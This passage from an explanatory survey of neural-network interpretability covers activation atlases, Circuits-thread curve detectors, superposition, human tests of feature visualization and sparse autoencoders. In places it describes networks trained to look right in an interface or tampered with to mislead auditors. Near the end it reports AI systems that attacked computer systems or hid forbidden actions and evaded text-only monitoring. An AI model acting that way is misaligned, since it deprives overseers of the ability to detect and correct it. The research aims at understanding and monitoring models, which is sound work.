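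The groups apply to only one photograph. The algorithm fits both matrices to that photograph's 196 rows, so S describes places in that picture and C describes channels that fired together in it. In another photograph, the same channels may fire separately, and others may matter more. The algorithm has to start again for each photograph, and a group from one may have no counterpart in another.

### Training a network through the interface

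Nearly all these techniques are differentiable, so a developer could use them to train a network as well as inspect it. Olah and Satyanarayan find this promising because people could give feedback on how a network reaches its decisions, and might catch a bias that rarely shows up in the decisions themselves. But they warn that this would optimize the network to look right in the interface, which "may lead to the model fooling us". For example, if reviewers penalized visible reliance on some feature, training might spread the same information over many neurons with attributions too small to appear on the screen. The network would then look better but behave the same, and the interface would be less useful for checking it.

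### Activation atlases

A semantic dictionary covers one photograph at a time. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview of everything a layer commonly represents, so they built an activation atlas, which maps the combinations of neurons that real photographs activate. They argue that showing every channel's picture would not provide this overview because a network rarely uses neurons in isolation. They compare studying single neurons to learning the 26 letters, which teaches a reader little about which words English has. Carter (2019) announced the atlas on Google's research site under the same title and describes it as a collaboration with colleagues at OpenAI.

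To make an atlas, the program runs one million random ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1 and keeps one spatial activation from each, at a random position away from the edges. That gives a million columns of perhaps 512 numbers each. UMAP, an algorithm for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, assigns each column a point so that similar columns tend to lie close together. The program lays a grid over the points, averages the columns in each cell, and draws each average by feature visualization. It can also label a cell with the class that its activations support most, using the same activation-times-gradient formula.

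The drawing step has an unusual objective. Let v be the average for a cell and h the activations that the optimized image produces at some position. The usual quantity to maximize is the dot product h · v, which equals ‖h‖ ‖v‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two. An image can score well on this by producing very strong activations in only roughly the right direction. Carter and colleagues therefore maximize

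(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

which is the dot product multiplied by cosⁿ θ. Suppose v has length 1. An image with activations of length 10 at 60 degrees to v has a dot product of 5, and one with activations of length 4 pointing exactly along v has a dot product of 4. With n = 1 the scores become 2.5 and 4, so the aligned image wins. Carter and colleagues also got better pictures by rescaling the activations to make them less stretched out in some directions, though they did not fully understand why.

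In the atlas for mixed4c, animal heads fill the top left. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals are below them, followed by feet on different kinds of ground, then bare ground, which blends into beaches and open water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. The water cells support "starfish" and "stingray" although no animal appears in them, so the network seems to use the setting as evidence for the animal. Comparing atlases gives some idea of how concepts develop. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, where both support "sandbar", but a single cell combines them in mixed5b.

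Some of the map's apparent structure may come from UMAP. For instance, a viewer can trace a smooth path from one person to a crowd, but Carter and colleagues drew such paths afterwards on the flat map and don't know what they correspond to in the original space.

### The baseball and the shark

An atlas can also cover only the activations that matter for particular classes. Carter and colleagues made one comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", and on the shark side they noticed a cell that looked like a baseball. Its activations in mixed5b supported various kinds of ball, "baseball" most strongly. They attribute this to one detector that responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth.

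They tested this prediction by pasting a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, which changed the network's top answer to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". A similar comparison suggested that the network recognizes scuba divers' air tanks partly with its detectors for steam locomotives. Pasting noodles next to a frying pan was less effective at changing the network's answer to "wok", and the noodle cell had also shown a smaller difference in attribution between the two classes.

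It is easy to pick a single example that works, so Carter and colleagues also tried sets of ten hand-picked patches, running each on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 photographs, or about 1 in 2 when the researchers counted the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each photograph. They compared each patch with one of random noise, since any patch might change the answer just by covering part of the whale.

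This is better evidence than most of the work described so far offers, because people used the pictures to predict how the network would behave and were right fairly often. It doesn't establish how much the atlas contributed, since anyone might guess that noodles suggest a wok, and nobody asked a second group to design patches without seeing an atlas. The baseball is more convincing evidence that the atlas helped, because it's hard to imagine anyone thinking of it without one.

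Carter and colleagues acknowledge that their patches fool a network far less reliably than adversarial patches designed by an optimizer. They also note that they tested only one network and that some pairs of classes yielded no usable patch. They find their patches interesting because people devised them from an understanding of the network.

### Limits of the atlas, and later maps

An atlas contains only what its sample of photographs activated. One million activations were more than necessary, as 100,000 were often enough. But even a large sample would leave things out if it came from the wrong kind of photograph. The result also depends on the settings. UMAP and t-SNE, an older algorithm for the same purpose, can produce different layouts, and a coarse grid can average away an important feature. Carter and colleagues tried grouping the activations with standard clustering algorithms instead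 of a grid, which would guarantee that each average lies close to activations the network produces. They went back to the grid because the clusters' pictures looked worse to them and a grid makes it easy to zoom.

The atlas also does not show how features combine. A layer can mix its few hundred channels in an enormous number of ways, and a flat map of sampled mixtures does not show which channels went into each or what new mixtures would do. A viewer also cannot match the atlases of two layers, because similar features land in unrelated places. Atlases of two slightly different networks are so hard to compare that Carter and colleagues consider them inadequate for helping researchers improve a model.

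Researchers have since made similar maps for newer networks. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) built atlases for a transformer that classifies microscope images of tissue, and had four pathologists label the atlas cells. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the pathologists' agreement was 0.82 for broad cancer groups but only 0.11 for the finest division into cancer types, which they also found harder to agree on in real images. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find 32,000 directions in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and released them as an interactive map. Classification uses directions spread widely across the map, while judging depth and outlining objects use directions in more compact regions.

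## From images to weights: the Circuits thread

How a network computes a neuron's response depends on the network's weights, which set how strongly each neuron excites or inhibits neurons in the next layer. Feature visualizations and activation atlases don't show this computation. In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights, according to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the Circuits thread.

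On his website, Chris Olah writes that he worked at Google Brain, led interpretability research at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. According to IQ.wiki's *Chris Olah*, he joined OpenAI in 2018 and left in 2020. His team there, Clarity, continued the work he had started. Gabriel Goh explained several neurons by their weights, and Nick Cammarata traced much larger circuits. In 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a browsable collection of neuron visualizations.

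The Circuits thread was a series of short articles in Distill, an online journal that Olah had co-founded. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, counting each channel once, which seemed few enough for a group to go through one by one. Later articles covered the network's first five layers, individual families of neurons, and ways of visualizing weights.

*Zoom In* makes three claims:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and is often just one neuron.
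- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

Olah and colleagues call these claims speculative and compare them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

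### Curve detectors

The main test case is a family of neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Curves make a useful test because they fall between edges, which almost everyone accepts that networks detect, and things as complex as ears or faces, which many researchers doubted that networks detect. *Zoom In* offers seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves, only one of which is feature visualization.

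| Argument | Finding |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimized images show curves |
| Dataset examples | The photographs that activate a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate the neuron near its preferred orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one neuron gradually stops firing and the next in the family starts |
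| Implementation | The incoming weights amount to a method for detecting curves |
| Use | Later neurons use the detectors to build circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Handwritten circuit | A replacement with weights set by hand behaves much like the original |

The argument from implementation shows best what the weights add. A curve detector gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. Let a_i be the activation of earlier detector i, and let δ run over the 25 cells of a 5 × 5 window. Before the network replaces negative values with zero, the later detector's response at position p is

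z(p) = b + Σ_i Σ_δ W_i(δ) · a_i(p + δ)

where b is a constant. Each earlier detector therefore has 25 weights, which a researcher can draw as a small square picture. For an earlier curve detector with the same orientation, the positive weights in this picture form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. At each point along the curve, the later neuron looks for a shorter piece of curve that fits there.

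Suppose five cells along the curve have a weight of 0.3 and the other 20 have −0.05. If the earlier detector fires with strength 2 in all five cells, it adds 5 × 0.3 × 2 = 3. If it fires with the same strength in a straight line of five cells, only one of which is on the curve, it adds 2 × (0.3 − 4 × 0.05) = 0.2. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve, so the shape ")" inhibits a neuron that detects "(". The whole pattern of weights rotates with the neuron's preferred orientation.

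InceptionV1 doesn't store these 25 weights directly. It mixes the earlier channels into a smaller set before applying the 5 × 5 window, so Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together. This ignores a step in between that replaces negative values with zero, which makes the pictures of weights slightly inaccurate. They also don't understand the role of many smaller weights. They conclude that curves make these neurons fire, and that other causes may exist but are rare or have a weaker effect.

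The same approach works for a more complex circuit that recognizes dog heads. Over several layers, the network detects left-facing and right-facing heads along separate paths, which inhibit each other. It then combines the two paths in neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had found this solution, since a network could have managed with a much cruder one, such as checking for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

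*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives a further reason for starting from the weights. Suppose a researcher expects a layer to contain a dog-head detector and trains a simple classifier on the layer's activations to find one. The classifier may succeed even if the layer has only separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a head very well. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the layer contains a dog-head detector. Tracing the weights would show whether the network had combined the parts by that layer.

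### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, differ from curve detectors in that they respond to several different kinds of things. Channel 55 of mixed4e, which *Feature Visualization* had already singled out, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It doesn't seem to be detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share, since its optimized images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections.

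A car detector in mixed4c suggests how polysemantic neurons arise. It detects windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, and it seems to respond only to cars. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a dedicated neuron. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so an inability to tell them apart can't explain why it mixed them.

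Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. A layer with n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Suppose a car adds 1 to each of ten dog neurons, while a typical dog adds 4 to one of them. A later neuron that sums all ten gets 10 from a car and 4 from a dog, so it can detect the car with a threshold of 5. This works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

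*Zoom In* uses superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, but superposition also limits feature visualization. If a feature is spread over many neurons, visualizing them one at a time won't reveal it. The claim that features are directions allows for this, but researchers still need a way to find the right directions, and *Zoom In* offers only hopes for one.

### Universality

*Zoom In* has much less support for its third claim. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and found some low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They call this evidence "anecdotal". Others had shown that neurons in different networks can be highly correlated, but correlated neurons may detect different features, as a fur detector and a dog-body detector would. A proper test would identify the same features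 in several layers of many networks and then check that the weights between them match.

Olah and colleagues also found high-low frequency detectors in all of these networks. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The team had not expected them. Some neuroscientists suggested that animal brains might contain them too, and Olah and colleagues thought that predicting a feature from an artificial network and then finding it in a brain would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

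Whether features are universal affects how much researchers gain from studying InceptionV1. If they are, each feature researchers identify helps with the next network, and they could eventually compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If not, they would have to start again with each important model. In 2023, Olah still thought universality was likely to hold to some extent. However, the examples in *Zoom In* are all low-level visual features, and researchers have long known that the first layers of vision networks resemble one another.

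### Do optimized images show what causes a neuron to fire?

*Zoom In* states that feature visualization "establishes a causal link", because the optimizer added everything in the image to make the neuron fire more. This is true of the optimized image, but it doesn't follow that the neuron fires for the same reason in response to a photograph, or that a person can work out the reason from the optimized image.

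Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested what people learn from optimized images. Participants saw reference images for a channel of InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with optimized images as references and 92% with photographs (guessing would give 50%). They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that looked especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones.

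So the optimized images do contain information, but less than the photographs they were supposed to improve on. One possible objection is that the task can't show which participants understood what activates a channel. Someone who mistook a dog channel for a grass channel could still choose the right photograph, because dogs and grass tend to appear together in the test photographs too.

In a follow-up experiment, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues dealt with this by changing the photographs (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two versions, one with a 90 × 90 pixel square covering the part where it reduced the activation most, and the other with the square where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the version that still activated the channel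 more. Each of five groups of 50 people saw a different kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs | 67% |
| Both | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the important part | 66% |
| None | 60% |

All four kinds of reference image helped a little, and none was significantly better than the others. Someone who saw no references and always chose the version with the main object less covered would have scored about 63%. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored 69% with optimized images and 73% with photographs.

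This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that optimized images are better than photographs at separating causes from coincidences. The square was large, though, and may often have covered several features, which would limit anyone's score. Most people could predict the effect for some channels, but for most channels they did little better than chance.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic doubt about whether the network processes optimized images as it processes photographs. They first altered networks to make feature visualization produce whatever they wanted, including the Mona Lisa, while barely changing the networks' behaviour on photographs. In one case, InceptionV1's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. This would matter if a company wanted to mislead an outside auditor, but few researchers need to worry about someone tampering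 with their network.

The experiment on an unaltered InceptionV1 is therefore more relevant. For each class, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations from its optimized image with those from photographs of that class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the level between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the level between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to 0, so the activations from an optimized cat resembled those from cat photographs about as much as the activations from flower photographs did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

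Optimized images have unnatural colours and textures, so some difference in the early layers is expected. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but argue that the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, should still show a resemblance. Their test covers only the class outputs at the end of the network, so the result may not apply to a curve detector in mixed3b, which has far fewer layers before it.

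They also prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the images with the highest and lowest activation guarantees no better prediction of a new image's activation than guessing halfway between the two extremes. For example, two functions can both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, with one staying near 0 until the very end and the other jumping almost to 1 immediately. They have the same minimum and maximum, but at x = 0.5 they differ by nearly 1. However, trained networks may be much more predictable than this worst case, and the human experiments suggest that the images do help somewhat.

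The best reply to all these results is that the case for curve detectors also rests on six arguments besides feature visualization. Photographs and drawn curves test the neuron without optimization, and the weights show how it works. Reading the weights should also expose the kind of tampering that Geirhos and colleagues carried out, because it requires extra connections. They themselves recommend combining feature visualization with other methods, and using it to form hypotheses about a neuron but not to confirm them.

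This reply works well for curve detectors but is less convincing for the rest of the network. Researchers could examine few of the 10,000 neurons this thoroughly, and some of the tests take much more effort for complex features. For the dog-head neuron, Olah and colleagues consider an optimized image together with photographs to be strong evidence already, but in the covered-photograph experiment, seeing both was no more helpful than seeing either alone. Interpreting the weights also depends on correct labels for earlier neurons, so a mistake about one neuron can lead to mistakes about later ones.

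### From vision to language models

At Anthropic, Olah turned from image classifiers to language models. The ideas of features and circuits carried over, as did the problem of superposition, which Olah described in 2023 as the main obstacle. Language models seem to have so much superposition that the larger patterns found in InceptionV1 were hard to find in them. Some parallels did appear. For example, neurons that respond to a particular word fragment in a particular language form a family, much as curve detectors do.

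Optimized images did not carry over. An optimizer can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't make one word slightly more like another without leaving ordinary text. More importantly, superposition makes single neurons a poor place to start. Sparse autoencoders address this by approximating a layer's activations a as

a ≈ Σ_j f_j · d_j

where the d_j are directions, usually many more than there are neurons, and training keeps most of the strengths f_j at zero for any one input. Each direction is a candidate feature that researchers can study without assigning it to a neuron. Anthropic still uses the method, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version for whole turns of a conversation.

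Researchers can then trace how features interact and test their findings by changing the features. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user states a harmful purpose. On 129 questions, its accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%. They traced the drop to attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text. Features related to harm and refusal combined to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

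This tests cause and effect much more directly than an optimized image does, because it changes the supposed cause and measures what happens to the model's answers. It follows the standard in *Zoom In* that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit it. But it covers only one narrow behaviour in one model, and Goel and colleagues present it as preliminary.

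Newer methods aim to make activations readable without tracing a whole circuit. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary text, using natural language autoencoders. These may share a weakness with the image generators used in feature visualization, since it can be hard to tell whether a detail comes from the activations or from the model that puts them into words. Another method, the Jacobian lens, uses gradients to read a layer instead of to create an input. It identifies concepts in a model's middle layers by averaging gradients over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it mainly by grouping similar activations and discarding groups that gave poor results.

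The larger goal has also changed. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems with more direct effects on AI safety. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

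The reasons are mostly practical, and Lindsey doesn't argue that full understanding is impossible. They include recent cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss what a model is doing. The team therefore wants to inspect activations to catch such behaviour as it happens and to investigate its causes afterwards.
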